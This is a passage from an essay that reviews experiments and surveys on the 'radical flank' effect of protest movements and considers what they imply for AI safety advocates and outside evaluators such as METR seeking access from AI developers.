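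The best-known experiments found a small positive effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, recruited 2,772 people for two online studies, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants first read about a group whose goal was either moderate or extreme and whose tactics were either peaceful or extreme. They all then read the same description of a second, moderate group. In the climate study, the extreme tactics included damaging the property of fossil fuel companies and throwing stones at their employees' cars.

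| Average support | First group peaceful | First group extreme in its tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate animal rights group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Moderate climate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The two studies used different scales, but in both the moderate group's gain in support was about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). If one picked a random participant from each column, the one who had read about extreme tactics would support the moderate group more strongly about 54% of the time. Extreme tactics also lowered support for the group that used them by far more than they raised support for the moderate group. In the animal rights study, the drop was 0.95, four times the moderate group's gain.

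Simpson and colleagues found no sign in either study that an extreme goal increased support for the moderate group. Their results therefore don't support the argument, sometimes made about AI, that demanding a ban on superintelligence makes a demand for outside testing look mild. In both studies, extreme tactics also helped the moderate group less when the group using them had an extreme goal too, though those differences could be due to chance.

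Later tests have been less consistent. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed people fake newspaper articles about protests. A British experiment with 485 participants used protests against a university that had cut back its sustainable catering, and a radical flank increased support for the moderates. An American experiment with 455 participants used protests about fracking, and the radical flank instead reduced support for the radicals. The American participants reacted more strongly to the protesters' tactics if they already sympathised with the cause.

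Evidence from a real protest, with real news coverage, is more favourable to the positive effect. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Within two weeks, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with greater support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. However, people who noticed the protest may have differed in other ways from people who didn't.

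Other experiments found harm to the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* describes three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and protests against Trump, in which tactics such as blocking traffic, damaging property or using inflammatory rhetoric lowered support because people identified less with the movement. Simpson and colleagues found no drop in support for the wider cause. If such a drop does occur, a confrontational group could help a moderate organisation while making its policies less popular, and an organisation that measured only its own approval might not notice. Some earlier studies of real movements found a positive effect and others found none.

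The positive results may partly reflect the experiments' design, since participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast unusually clear. Simpson and colleagues thought that people who heard about the moderates much later might be more likely to lump them together with the radicals. They also expected that opponents could weaken or reverse the effect by persuading the public that the two groups were the same. A developer could try to discredit METR this way by treating it as part of the same movement as street protesters. Moderates can respond by publicly distancing themselves from radicals, as the Center for AI Safety did after John Sherman's remarks about burning down the labs.

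Most campaigning against AI developers is much milder than the radical tactics in these studies. Simpson and colleagues used marches, teach-ins and peaceful demonstrations as their moderate condition, so the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters would have counted as moderate. An open letter or a harsh report is milder still. The experiments therefore give evaluators little reason to expect public critics either to help them by contrast or to embarrass them.

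They also measured what ordinary people think of a group, while an evaluator's access depends on a few executives. Those executives might prefer METR to protesters and offer it better terms, or they might decide that all outside critics are trouble. A different experiment would be needed to find out, perhaps one that showed managers at technology companies the same request from an evaluator, with and without news of a protest, and asked how much access they would grant.
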